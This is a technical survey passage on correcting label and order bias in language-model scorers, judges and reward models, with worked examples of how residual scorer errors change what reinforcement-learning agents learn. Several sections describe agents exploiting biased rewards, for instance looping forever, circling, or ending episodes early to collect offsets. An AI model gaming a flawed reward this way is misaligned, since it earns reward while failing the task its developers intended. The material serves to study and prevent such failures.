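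Batch averages work well when one answer word dominates. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) tested 20 pairs of answer words on five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. It compared corrections in 86 combinations, and in 45 of these the model preferred the same word for nearly every input. Contextual calibration restored balance in 16 of the 45. Batch calibration restored it in all 45, but accuracy recovered in only 36. In the other nine, the centered scores contained no information about the input, and in eight of those none of the corrections worked. The inputs were evenly split between the two answers, which is when a batch average should work best.

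The choice of label words also matters in a robot prompt. When Guo and Yuan asked the base version of Qwen3.5 9B to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", it answered "unsafe" at least 97% of the time if the prompt had four or more worked examples, whatever their order. All five models could use "strong" and "weak" as labels. Another model, iLLaDA, leaned toward "safe" without examples but always answered "unsafe" with four or more. Correcting its scores with a prior estimated without the examples would have pushed them further toward "unsafe", so the developer has to estimate the prior with the complete prompt.

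Contextual calibration and batch calibration helped little in a more practical setting. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had two models classify extracts from computer logs as normal or anomalous, when half were anomalous. They tested 24 combinations of model, log collection and prompt. The model called more than 85% or fewer than 15% of the extracts anomalous in 11 combinations without correction, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration. Centering the average log-odds at zero does not put half the cases on each side if a few extreme scores dominate the average.

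Showing the model three similar past extracts with their correct labels did help. None of the eight combinations with that prompt was so one-sided, even without a correction. Those examples change with each input, whereas a label prior is the same for every input. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) likewise argues, more generally, that most existing methods correct only the label prior, which leaves other persistent mistakes in place, especially with many classes.

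### PriDe: separating the label from the content

When the options have letters, a developer can estimate the label prior without an empty prompt or judged examples, because the content can move from letter to letter. PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, assumes that the probability of label i, with the options in order π, is

P(label i | π) = prior(i) × c(option at i in π) / Z_π.

Here c is the scorer's belief about an option's content, and Z_π makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula assumes that this belief doesn't depend on where the option appears, and that the preference for a label doesn't depend on which option it marks. The prior covers position bias and label bias together because each letter keeps its place in the list.

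To isolate the prior, take logarithms and average over the n cyclic orders:

mean log P(label i) = log prior(i) + (1/n) Σ_j log c(j) − mean log Z.

Over those orders, every option appears once at label i, so the sum over j is the same for every label. The last term is also the same for every label, so the averages differ only through log prior(i). Exponentiating the averages and rescaling them gives the prior.

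The example from the previous section, with a 2:1 belief in X and a 3:1 prior for A, gives these numbers.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| X at A | 0.857 | 0.143 |
| X at B | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Geometric mean | 0.717 | 0.239 |
| Rescaled: the estimated prior | 0.750 | 0.250 |

The estimate of 0.75 for A matches the true 3:1 prior. When X is at A, dividing 0.857 by 0.75 and 0.143 by 0.25 gives 1.143 and 0.571, which rescale to 0.667 and 0.333, the original 2:1 belief. The method averages logarithms because using the arithmetic mean of A's probabilities, 0.729, would have left X at 0.691 instead of 0.667.

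For a single question, the procedure is equivalent to averaging log-odds over the orders and takes the same number of model calls. Zheng and colleagues reduced the number of calls by estimating the prior on about 5% of the questions and applying the average estimate to the rest. This takes an average of 1.15 calls per four-option question instead of 4. Samples of 2% to 20% gave stable priors. Because gpt-3.5-turbo returned no probabilities, they drew 100 answers per prompt and used the answer frequencies instead.

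PriDe uses plain cyclic averaging to score the 5% sample from which it estimates the label preference, and this compresses the gaps between options. The compression is harmless in a test, but a reward needs one scale for all states, so the developer should divide the sample's probabilities by the estimated preference too. Like permutation averaging, PriDe cannot detect a preference for the word "good" over "bad" in a lettered list.

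Ok and colleagues found that correcting for one shared prior leaves much of the bias in place. On tests with at least three options, PriDe reduced the average accuracy gap between the best and worst letter from 16.7 to 9.6 points, and a variant of batch calibration reduced it to 8.2. Neither method noticeably changed the flip rate. Multiplying each option's probabilities from one order and its reversal also reduced the gap to 8.2 points, and it removed about a third of the flips.

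Reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so it cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. PriDe can estimate both kinds of preference. Applying PriDe first and then combining each order with its reversal reduced the gap to 5.3 points and raised accuracy by 2.9 points, whereas PriDe alone raised accuracy by 0.5 points. The combination also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.6 points.

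The flips may remain because the label preference varies from question to question. Suppose that a scorer prefers A by 9:1 in half of all states and has no preference in the rest. The average prior for A is 0.70, or odds of 2.33:1. For a move whose content favors "good" by 2:1, with "good" at A, the corrected probability of "good" is 0.89 in a state of the first kind and 0.46 in a state of the second. The rewards are 0.77 and −0.08, but both should be 0.33.

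### Using a prior on a different task

The evidence on whether a prior carries over to other subjects is mixed. Zheng and colleagues estimated priors on one of MMLU's four subject groups or on the science test ARC, then applied them to the others. The priors still reduced selection bias, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. The researchers recommend estimating the prior again whenever the domain is likely to change.

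Bhatt and Ivanova are more pessimistic about transfer. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. By that standard, 22% of transfers between question sets and 10% of transfers between models of the same family succeeded. Averaged over all pairs of models, the transferred correction slightly increased the bias. Their criterion is strict, particularly where there was little accuracy to gain. Their questions also included answers such as "Yes" and "No", whose priors may depend more on the subject than the priors of letters do.

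A prior transferred from one dataset to another can even shift the results in the wrong direction. Patel and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same instructions for four log collections, with no examples. Both models reported too many anomalies in the same two collections and too few in the other two. A prior estimated on a collection where they reported too many would have increased the error on one where they reported too few. The prior also needs to be estimated separately for each label order. In tests with rating scales, *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses one "N/A" prompt for the natural order and another for the reversed order. The errors that remained varied with the model and the label format.

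### How training changes the prior

A prior fitted early in training can become inaccurate even if the scorer and prompt stay the same, because the agent's behavior changes which states the scorer sees. A fixed test set doesn't have this problem. The island robot at first wanders into every part of the grid, and later it keeps to a few safe routes. In the example with two kinds of state, suppose that the scorer prefers A by 9:1 near the water and has no preference elsewhere. The untrained robot visits both kinds, so the average prior falls between the two preferences. The trained robot stays away from the water, so that prior is wrong for nearly every state it visits, and moves that should earn 0.33 earn −0.08.

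Updating the prior with a batch average creates a different problem, because the reward then depends on the current policy. For example, a scorer with no label preference might give good moves log-odds of +2 and bad moves −2. Without a correction, the rewards P(good) − P(bad) would be 0.76 and −0.76. The table shows how batch calibration changes these rewards as the agent improves.

| Good moves in the batch | Mean log-odds | Reward, good move | Reward, bad move |
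|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.60 | 0.95 | −0.20 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| 90% | 1.60 | 0.20 | −0.95 |
| 99% | 1.96 | 0.02 | −0.96 |

A good move earns almost the full reward while the agent is bad and almost nothing once the agent is good. If the reward is the corrected log-odds, the gap between a good move and a bad one stays at 4, but the rewards in each batch sum to zero however well the agent behaves, so a graph of total reward would be flat throughout training. A running average changes more slowly but has the same bias, and it also depends on the states the agent visited earlier.

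PriDe is less affected by this problem because it compares the same state under different orders, so a larger share of good moves does not by itself change the estimate. If a new estimate from recent states differs from the old one by more than sampling error, the label preference in those states has probably changed. A shift in a batch average could equally mean that the agent has improved.

For a reward, it is therefore safer to fit the prior on a fixed set of states and freeze it. The set should include states from an untrained agent and from a trained one, such as the agent from a short trial run. The developer can periodically repeat the estimate on recent states and use the size of the drift to decide whether to refit. When P(good) is near 0.5, a drift of 0.2 in the log-odds changes the reward by about 0.1.

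Refitting the prior changes the reward for every state, including those already visited. Agents such as Choi and colleagues' deep Q-network learn from stored experience, so they would learn from a mix of rewards computed with the old and new priors. The developer can avoid this by storing the uncorrected log-odds and applying the current prior each time the agent learns from them. Total rewards from before and after a refit are comparable only if the developer recomputes both with the same prior.

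### Choosing a correction

The table compares the methods for a scorer that supplies the reward directly. It lists the scorer calls each method needs beyond the one required for each state.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Best suited to | Main risk in a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Probabilities | 1 to 3 calls per prompt | Answer words, with no neutral option | "N/A" can look like an answer |
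| Domain-context calibration | Probabilities, sample descriptions | About 20 calls per prompt | Answer words with strong associations | Removes real knowledge of the task |
| Batch calibration | Probabilities | None | Diagnosis on a balanced set | Reward depends on the policy |
| Response Bias Correction | Probabilities, about 100 judged states | About 100 calls, plus the judging | Answer words | Unequal strength of good and bad cases |
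| PriDe | Probabilities or repeated samples | n − 1 calls for each state in the estimation sample | Lettered or numbered lists | One prior for states that differ |
| Null-prompt counts, as in *SCOPE* | Text answers only | Thousands of calls | Lists without labels | Preference may differ when there is content |

For a lettered list, PriDe is the natural choice if the developer doesn't have enough compute to score every state in several orders. With only two options, asking in both orders takes one more call and corrects each state separately, so a shared prior is worthwhile mainly when scoring uses most of the training compute or the list is long. For answer words, Response Bias Correction has the best support, and the judged states it needs are also useful for checking the scorer's accuracy. An "N/A" prompt takes little compute and gives a second estimate. If the two estimates differ on which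 word the scorer favors, the developer should change the words before trying to correct for the preference.

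## Order bias in judges and reward models, and how training reduces it

A pairwise judge reads one candidate before the other, so its verdict can depend on which comes first. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists this as an inherent weakness of feedback from AI models. Lee and colleagues measured the effect in three sizes of Google's PaLM 2, which they used to label pairs of summaries. Each judge reasoned about a pair, gave its preference, and then did the same with the order swapped. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary.

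| Judge | Same position both times | Position chosen in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | First, 94% of the time |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second, 91% of the time |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |

When the smallest judge chose the same position in both orders, it nearly always chose the second, so its flips were not random. A judge that chose at random would also choose the same position on about half the pairs, but those cases would split evenly between first and second. The largest judge preferred the first position, so a correction fitted to one size could make another size worse.

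The reward model trained on the smallest judge's labels agreed with human raters on 66.4% of pairs, compared with 74.2% for the largest judge's labels, even though the labels were averaged over both orders. When a judge's preference flips with the order, averaging often produces a near-tie, which carries little information. The small judge may also have been worse at assessing summaries.

Judges trained specifically to compare responses can also be strongly biased by their order. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested several such judges with the responses in their original order, reversed, and randomly mixed. On PPE-IFEval, a test of instruction following, the reasoning judge RRM-7B chose the better response in 75.8% of pairs in one order and 29.6% in the other. That 46-point difference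 means its verdict changed with the order in at least 46% of pairs. With mixed orders, its accuracy was 51.0%, about the same as guessing. A developer who tested only the favorable order would have thought it a fairly good judge.

The accuracy gap between the two fixed orders, averaged over six tests, was about 22 points for RRM-7B and 4.2 and 5.7 points for two versions of another judge, RM-R1-7B. A small gap doesn't guarantee a low flip rate, because if the better response comes first in half the pairs, a preference for the first position helps as often as it hurts, and the gap can be zero.

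Judges of video are also sensitive to order. In *AesRM*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained two judges to compare the visual quality of generated videos, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. On pairs labeled by art experts, swapping the videos flipped the direct judge's preference 16.4% of the time, the reasoning judge's 21.1%, and that of UniRM, an existing general-purpose judge, 29.9%. On another test, GenAI-Bench, all three flipped on 10% to 11% of pairs. Reasoning first made the judge slightly more accurate on the expert pairs (69.4% against 68.9%) but no less sensitive to order.

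### Why close pairs flip

Suppose the content of two candidates favors X over Y by q on the log-odds scale, and coming first adds b to a candidate's log-odds. The log-odds for X are q + b when X comes first and q − b when it comes second. Swapping the order flips the verdict exactly when q lies between −b and b, so a given bias changes the verdict only for pairs that the judge rates as close.

The results of Zheng, Yuan and colleagues fit this account. Before any training against order bias, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both orders on 83% to 85% of pairs in three tests of judging, where its accuracy was 79% to 85%. On the harder JudgeBench, it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 62% of pairs, and its accuracy was 55%. *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. Llama-3-8B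 favored option D and Bloomz favored option A, both more strongly on questions they got wrong.

This evidence is about difficulty, and none of these studies directly measured the quality gap in each pair. Difficulty is also only part of the explanation, since Han and colleagues' judges were about equally accurate on their two video tests (excluding ties) but flipped much more often on one.

For a reward, the relevant gap is between the agent's own responses. Two of its responses to the same prompt are often more alike than the strong and weak responses in a benchmark, so the flip rate measured on benchmark pairs may be lower than the rate on the agent's responses.

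### Reward models that score one text at a time

A reward model that scores each candidate separately can still learn order bias from its training labels. Suppose a judge chooses the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. If the first response always comes from the same source, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that source's responses an extra reward of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model can then learn to favor that source's style. If the developer randomizes the order, each source wins half the time, so the expected difference in reward is zero and the bias only adds noise to the labels.

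The order of options can also affect the finished reward model directly when the text it reads contains a list. For example, a prompt might offer the agent four moves, and the response might be "The answer is B". The reward model scores one response at a time, but it also reads the prompt, so its score can depend on the letter and position of the chosen move.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this in five reward models. Three were Skywork models trained with the same method on different base models, and one of them led the RewardBench2 ranking. The others were AllenAI's Llama-based model and an older one based on DeBERTa. Each question listed four options, and the reward model scored each answer as a separate response. The model was counted as correct if it gave the right answer the highest reward.

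The researchers put the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn and measured accuracy at each position. An unbiased model would be equally accurate at all four. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions, in percentage points, before and after a correction described below.

| Question set | DeBERTa | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
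|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K-MC) | 27.7 → 4.3 | 10.8 → 7.9 | 7.6 → 7.7 | 7.8 → 6.4 | 17.2 → 16.0 |
| MMLU | 15.0 → 7.7 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 0.8 → 0.9 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 1.4 → 1.5 |
| PlausibleQA | 26.7 → 2.7 | 10.8 → 8.0 | 5.9 → 5.9 | 9.2 → 6.8 | 14.3 → 13.5 |
| BigBench | 19.8 → 10.9 | 6.1 → 7.5 | 3.8 → 3.8 | 2.4 → 2.2 | 6.1 → 6.9 |

Fein and colleagues summarize the deviations before correction as 2 to 28%, though the smallest was 0.8%. DeBERTa favored the last option, and the other four models favored the first over the last. The bias varied more between question sets than between some of the models, so a result on MMLU is a poor guide to the bias on mathematics questions.

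They also listed the options in a sentence, without letters, and compared accuracy when the right answer came first with accuracy when it came last. The gap on mathematics was 24.3 points for Skywork-Llama-8B, even though this model had one of the smallest deviations with lettered options. Testing a reward model with only one layout can therefore miss a large bias.

### Removing the bias from inside the model

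The correction uses the reward model's *activations*, the internal numbers from which it computes the reward. Fein and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the final layer, written as a vector h. For each position, they subtracted the average vector for correct answers elsewhere in the list from the average for correct answers at that position. They scaled the resulting directions to length one and made them perpendicular to each other. With p_k for these directions, the correction is

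h′ = h − Σ_k (p_k · h) p_k,

which removes the part of h that lies along any of them. If the reward is a linear function of the activations, r = w · h, the correction changes it by −Σ_k (p_k · h)(w · p_k). It therefore has no effect on the reward if the weights w ignore the position directions.

According to the table, the correction significantly reduced the deviation for DeBERTa on all four question sets, AllenAI's model on three and Skywork-Qwen-8B on two. The accompanying text lists Skywork-Qwen-0.6B in place of Skywork-Qwen-8B. Only DeBERTa, the least accurate of the five models, improved by a large amount. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the most accurate, the correction had no effect when the options were lettered and reduced the gap only from 24.3 points to 19.1 when they were not.

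The correction needs labeled questions (500 for each of three question sets and 1,172 for BigBench) but no retraining. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, within the 5-point limit the researchers had set. The correction is worth trying on a reward model with a strong bias, but a single direction per position evidently doesn't capture all of the bias in the better models.

Choi, Xu and colleagues change the weights instead. Their method, Bias Node Pruning, starts with questions that a model answers correctly in some orders and incorrectly in others. For each question, they subtract the average final-layer activations for the correct answers from the average for the incorrect ones. The average difference over 32 questions is the bias vector b. The model's output matrix W turns activations into logits, and each row i of W gets the score

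Σ_j b_i W_ij,

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. They set the rows with the highest scores to zero, 32 rows in Llama-3 and Mistral and 128 in Bloomz.

| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | Original | Pruned | "I don't know" added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% | 56.7% | 60.7% | 65.3% |
| Bloomz-7B | 43.9% | 46.8% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 69.5% |

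Pruning helped Llama-3 and Bloomz but not Mistral. Adding "I don't know" to the answer options, then ignoring its probability when choosing an answer, helped all three models more than pruning did and requires no access to the weights. Together, the two changes improved Llama-3 by 13 points, which is the 24.9% relative gain that the paper headlines.

The scoring rule is also hard to justify mathematically. A row's total measures how much it shifts all the logits together, but the softmax cancels any shift common to all of them. A preference for A over B depends on the differences between logits, which the total doesn't measure. Choi, Xu and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions, not pairwise judging. In pairwise judging, another method that disables parts of the model sharply reduced Qwen3-8B's consistency on one test.

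### Training with balanced orders

A developer who has pairs of answers with known preferences can train the judge on them. The simplest precaution is to randomize the order of the answers in each pair, so that a judge that always chooses the same position is right only half the time.

Xu and colleagues did this in Rubric-ARM, a system with two models. One writes a list of criteria from the user's request alone, and the other compares two responses against the list. Reinforcement learning trains the models in turn, rewarding them when the verdict matches the known preference. The judge's accuracy differed by an average of 1.2 points between the two fixed response orders, compared with 2.4 for Rubric-RM, a similar system trained only on examples. Accuracy over a wider set of tests rose from 70.1% to 74.8%.

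Xu and colleagues credit random ordering with greatly reducing the bias, but they did not train a version without it. Rubric-RM's gap was already small. Much of the stability may therefore come from the criteria, which the first model writes before either response is used.

They still use both orders when the judge rewards an agent. A response earns 1 if it beats a reference response in both orders, 0.5 if it wins in only one, and 0 if it loses in both. A judge that always chose the first response would give every response 0.5, so the agent would learn nothing from it. For direct preference optimization, which trains an agent on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, they keep only the pairs where the judge prefers the same response in both orders.

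With a judge like PaLM 2 XS, this filter would discard 56% of the pairs, and it would probably discard close comparisons most often. It also keeps every pair on which the judge is wrong in both orders.

A judge can favor one position even when its training examples are balanced by order. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), Jia, Yang and colleagues trained a judge of creative writing that scores two texts from 0 to 10. They began with critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only the pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, and included both orders of each pair in the training data. The trained judge favored the second text instead.

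Reinforcement learning on balanced pairs, with a reward for correct verdicts, then brought the average share of verdicts for the first text close to 50%. That share still varied from batch to batch. To reduce the variation, Jia and colleagues changed how strongly training reinforces each correct verdict. For a verdict in favor of the first text, the multiplier is

(number of verdicts for the second text) / (half the batch size),

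and the reverse for a verdict in favor of the second. If 60 of 100 verdicts favor the first text, correct verdicts for the first count 0.8 times as much as usual and correct verdicts for the second 1.2 times.

Jia and colleagues show in a plot that the weighting visibly reduced the variance of the share across batches. The average share had approached 50% without the weighting. They do not compare the judge's accuracy with and without it.

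If a model picks the first answer 50% of the time, that is also weak evidence that order no longer matters, because a preference for the first answer on some prompts cancels out a preference for the second on others. The same happens in the spread of recall.

### Rewarding agreement across orders

Permutation-Aware GRPO (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues) trains a judge directly to make the same choice whichever order the responses appear in. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Ordinary GRPO treats each order as a separate prompt. Suppose a judge is right in all four samples when the better response comes first and wrong in all four when it comes second. No sample's reward differs from the average for its order, so the judge learns nothing from these samples.

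The new method pools the samples from all orders of a question. The strength of reinforcement for each sample is (r − μ)/σ, where r is the sample's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the pool. This formula omits a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, the correct samples now have above-average rewards and the incorrect ones have below-average rewards.

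The method also adds a reward for agreement. Each sample gets +1 or −1 for accuracy. It then gets +λ if the paired sample from the other order chose the same candidate, and −λ if it did not. With four options, agreement instead means matching the most common choice in the pool. The total reward for a pair of samples, leaving out small terms for length and format, is as follows:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Total reward | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
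|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 2 + 2λ | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Right in one | −2λ | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Wrong in both | −2 + 2λ | −1 | 0 | 2 |

When λ is above 0.5, a judge gets a higher reward for being wrong in both orders than for being right in only one. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues use λ = 1. A judge can therefore increase its reward by making its errors consistent, although being right in both orders always gets the highest reward.

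Results on MT-Bench, a set of pairwise comparisons, show some of this effect. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B. The share of pairs it got wrong in both orders is the share with consistent verdicts minus the share it got right in both orders.

| Training | Accuracy | Right in both | Wrong in both | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.7% | 65.4% | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| With agreement reward only | 75.2% | 66.5% | 16.6% | 16.9% |
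| With pooled orders only | 76.6% | 67.8% | 16.4% | 15.8% |
| Both, λ = 0.5 | 78.0% | 69.8% | 16.6% | 13.6% |
| Both, λ = 1 | 77.6% | 71.7% | 16.3% | 12.0% |
| Both, λ = 2 | 76.5% | 70.5% | 18.1% | 11.4% |

The full method with λ = 1 reduced flips by 7.4 points compared with ordinary GRPO, and most of those pairs became correct in both orders. Raising λ to 2 reduced flips by another 0.6 points, but consistent errors rose by 1.8 points and accuracy fell. The agreement reward on its own also lowered accuracy slightly.

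Most of the improvement over the untrained model came before these additions. Without training, Llama-3.1-8B flipped on 74.8% of pairs when it answered directly and 31.8% when it reasoned first. After the full training, these rates fell to 14.5% and 12.0%. The direct-answer result matters most for a reward read from the first token, but Zheng, Yuan and colleagues measured choices, not option probabilities, which can change even when the choice stays the same.

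The judge had trained only on pairs with the letters in alphabetical order, and the training also transferred poorly to some other layouts. On PreferenceBench, its verdicts agreed 87.2% of the time when the candidates were swapped in the trained layout. Agreement fell to 66.9% when each candidate kept its letter and only the order changed, and to 62.8% when only the letters changed. A developer should therefore train with the layout the reward will use, or vary letters and positions separately during training.

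### Why agreement needs accuracy beside it

With two candidates, a flipped verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other. If a is the accuracy averaged over both orders and f is the flip rate, then

right in both = a − f/2, and wrong in both = 1 − a − f/2.

Training can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. Suppose that it reduces the judge's flip rate from 40% to zero while accuracy stays at 60%. The share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders rises from 40% to 60%, and the share it gets wrong in both orders rises from 20% to 40%.

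Training can make a two-order reward worse if it replaces flipped verdicts with consistent errors. When a verdict flips with the order, each candidate wins once and the average favors neither, but when the judge is wrong in both orders, the worse candidate gets the full reward. Qwen3-32B shifted slightly toward consistent errors on JudgeBench when trained with permutation-aware GRPO instead of ordinary GRPO. Its verdicts agreed across the two orders on 75.2% of pairs, up from 74.2%. However, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 59.4%, and the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from 29.1% to 31.8%.

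When comparing judges, a developer should report accuracy, the flip rate and the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders, using pairs of answers as close in quality as those the agent will produce. Pooling the two orders during training is safer than giving a large reward for agreement between them. Even a trained judge should score each pair in both orders, because the three judges still flipped on 25% to 42% of JudgeBench pairs after permutation-aware training.

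## Which scoring errors change what the agent learns

No correction removes all the error from a scorer's probabilities. Some of the remaining errors only slow down training. Others change which policy earns the most reward, so the agent gets worse at the real task as it learns to earn more reward.

In the table, r is the reward that an error-free scorer would give.

| Error | What the agent receives | Effect on the best policy |
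|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | r + b | None if every episode has the same length; otherwise it favors long episodes (b above 0) or short ones (b below 0) |
| Change of scale | k × r, with k above 0 | None if the score is the whole reward; otherwise it changes the balance with other rewards |
| Random noise | r + a new error at each query, zero on average | None, but learning takes longer |
| Error that varies with the state | r + e(state) | Can change it, even if each error is small |

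An agent that writes text usually gets one reward per response, so an offset adds the same amount to every reward and does no harm. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also cancels a change of scale. For such an agent, the harmful errors are those that differ between responses to the same prompt. Offsets and changes of scale are more likely to harm an agent that gets a score at every step.

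A change of scale matters when the agent must weigh the score against another reward. In the earlier example with a penalty of 0.2 per move, plain averaging over option orders could shrink the score from 0.333 to 0.129, making the move no longer worthwhile.

Noise is harmless only if the scorer draws a new error each time it scores a state. If the developer stores the scores, the agent will seek out the states whose errors raise their scores most. On a hypothetical grid of 20 equally good squares, with stored errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score is about 0.19 too high on average, and an agent that stays on that square receives the excess at every step.

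### A bonus at every step

In another invented task, a goal worth 1 is five steps away, reaching it ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. An error-free scorer would give each step a reward of zero, but label bias adds 0.1. When the scorer is undecided, a shift of 0.2 in the log-odds is enough to do this. An agent that goes straight to the goal gets

0.99⁴ × 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴) = 0.96 + 0.49 = 1.45,

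and an agent that stays out forever gets 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. The best policy is now to avoid the goal. A time limit of 100 steps doesn't solve the problem, because staying out still returns 6.3.

Staying out forever is better whenever the bonus exceeds (1 − γ)/γ times the value of the goal, however far away the goal is. Here the threshold is 0.0101, which a scorer reaches by giving "good" a probability of just over 0.505 instead of 0.5. The threshold is 0.11 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.001 with 0.999, so agents that plan further ahead are more sensitive to this error.

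A negative offset rewards ending the episode early. Suppose the offset is −0.3 per step in the same task, and the agent can end the episode on its first step by entering the water, with no other penalty. Going to the goal gives a return of 0.96 − 1.47 = −0.51, while entering the water gives −0.30. If the goal is 20 steps away, an offset of −0.05 per step is enough to make entering the water better.

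Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) observed both effects in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. In the method they studied, a network estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert, and the agent's reward is a function of D. Agents with the reward −log(1 − D), which is never negative, tended to loop in small grid tasks without finishing them. Agents with the reward log D, which is never positive, completed simple tasks even when D was fixed at 0.5 and the reward therefore contained no information about the expert. Success was the only way to end those episodes. The same reward led to poor policies in tasks that also ended when the agent opened a wrong door or touched lava.

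Rewards made from a scorer's probabilities have the same tendencies. P(good) is never negative, so it favors long episodes, while log P(good) is never positive, so it favors short ones. Jena and colleagues recommend the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign and did significantly better in the tasks with several endings. But the log-odds have the right zero point only if the scorer has no default preference between the labels. A label prior of 3:1 for "good" adds 1.10 to the reward at every step, far above the threshold in the example.

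*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learned rewards, isolates this problem with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that gives every state a negative reward in both versions does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version. An algorithm can therefore do well on a single task only because its offset happens to suit that task.

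Designers sometimes add a constant offset to a reward on purpose. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated muscle-driven body receives a reward of 1 − f per step, where f is an effort penalty. It survived about as well when trained on survival alone, which suggests that the constant 1 supplied most of the incentive to survive.

Reward models trained on preferences have an arbitrary offset. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that this offset can determine whether ending an episode is desirable. It proposes treating the end of a task as a state with zero reward that the agent never leaves, and including that state when training on the preferences. Another common solution is to give every episode the same length. The agent must then keep receiving scores after it reaches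 the goal, so that the total offset is the same for every episode.

### A bonus for unclear states

A fixed label prior shifts the log-odds equally in every state but changes the probabilities most where the scorer's probability for each label is near 50%, as the table shows for a 3:1 prior in favor of "good".

| P(good) from the content alone | P(good) with the prior | Increase in P(good) | Increase in log-odds |
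|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 1.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.10 |
| 0.98 | 0.993 | 0.013 | 1.10 |

If the reward is P(good) − P(bad), the bonus is twice the increase in P(good). The prior preserves the ranking of single states, but it can reverse the ranking of two routes. In an invented example, a robot must patrol one of two loops forever. The first alternates between a clearly safe square (P(good) = 0.98) and a risky one (0.10), for an average reward of 0.08. The second has only unclear squares (0.50), for an average of zero. With the prior, the averages become 0.24 and 0.50, so the unclear loop earns more reward. A prior for "bad" would instead make the robot avoid unclear squares.

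With a log-odds reward, the prior adds 1.10 to the reward for both loops, so the clearer one still scores higher. Because the patrol never ends, this constant doesn't change what the agent learns. In a task that ends at a goal, the developer would have to remove it. If the prior varies from state to state, neither scale keeps the error constant.

### Comparisons in a fixed order

Some rewards come from comparing the agent's new state with its old one. If the prompt always lists the new state second, and the scorer gives the second option a probability of 0.6 when the two are equally good, then a log-odds reward is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 for every step that leaves the state equally good. A robot that walks around a block of four squares ends where it began and receives 1.62 per lap before discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever gives a total discounted reward of 40.5.

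Such behavior has occurred with hand-written rewards. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent earned a reward for riding toward the goal and received no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

Asking in both orders and averaging the log-odds removes the 0.405. A loop can still yield a net positive reward if the scorer's preferences are circular, for example if it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

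If a reward model is trained to give each state a single score, and the agent's reward is the change in that score, the agent cannot gain reward by going around a loop, because the changes sum to zero. The scores can still contain some of the order bias. The bias cancels if the training data contain each move and its reverse equally often. But a move that the agent cannot undo, such as unlocking a door or breaking a vase, appears in only one direction, so the later state's score is too high.

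### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Let Φ(s) be any score of a state, which they call a *potential*. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the developer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task's own reward. Over an episode of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum of these additions is

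[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

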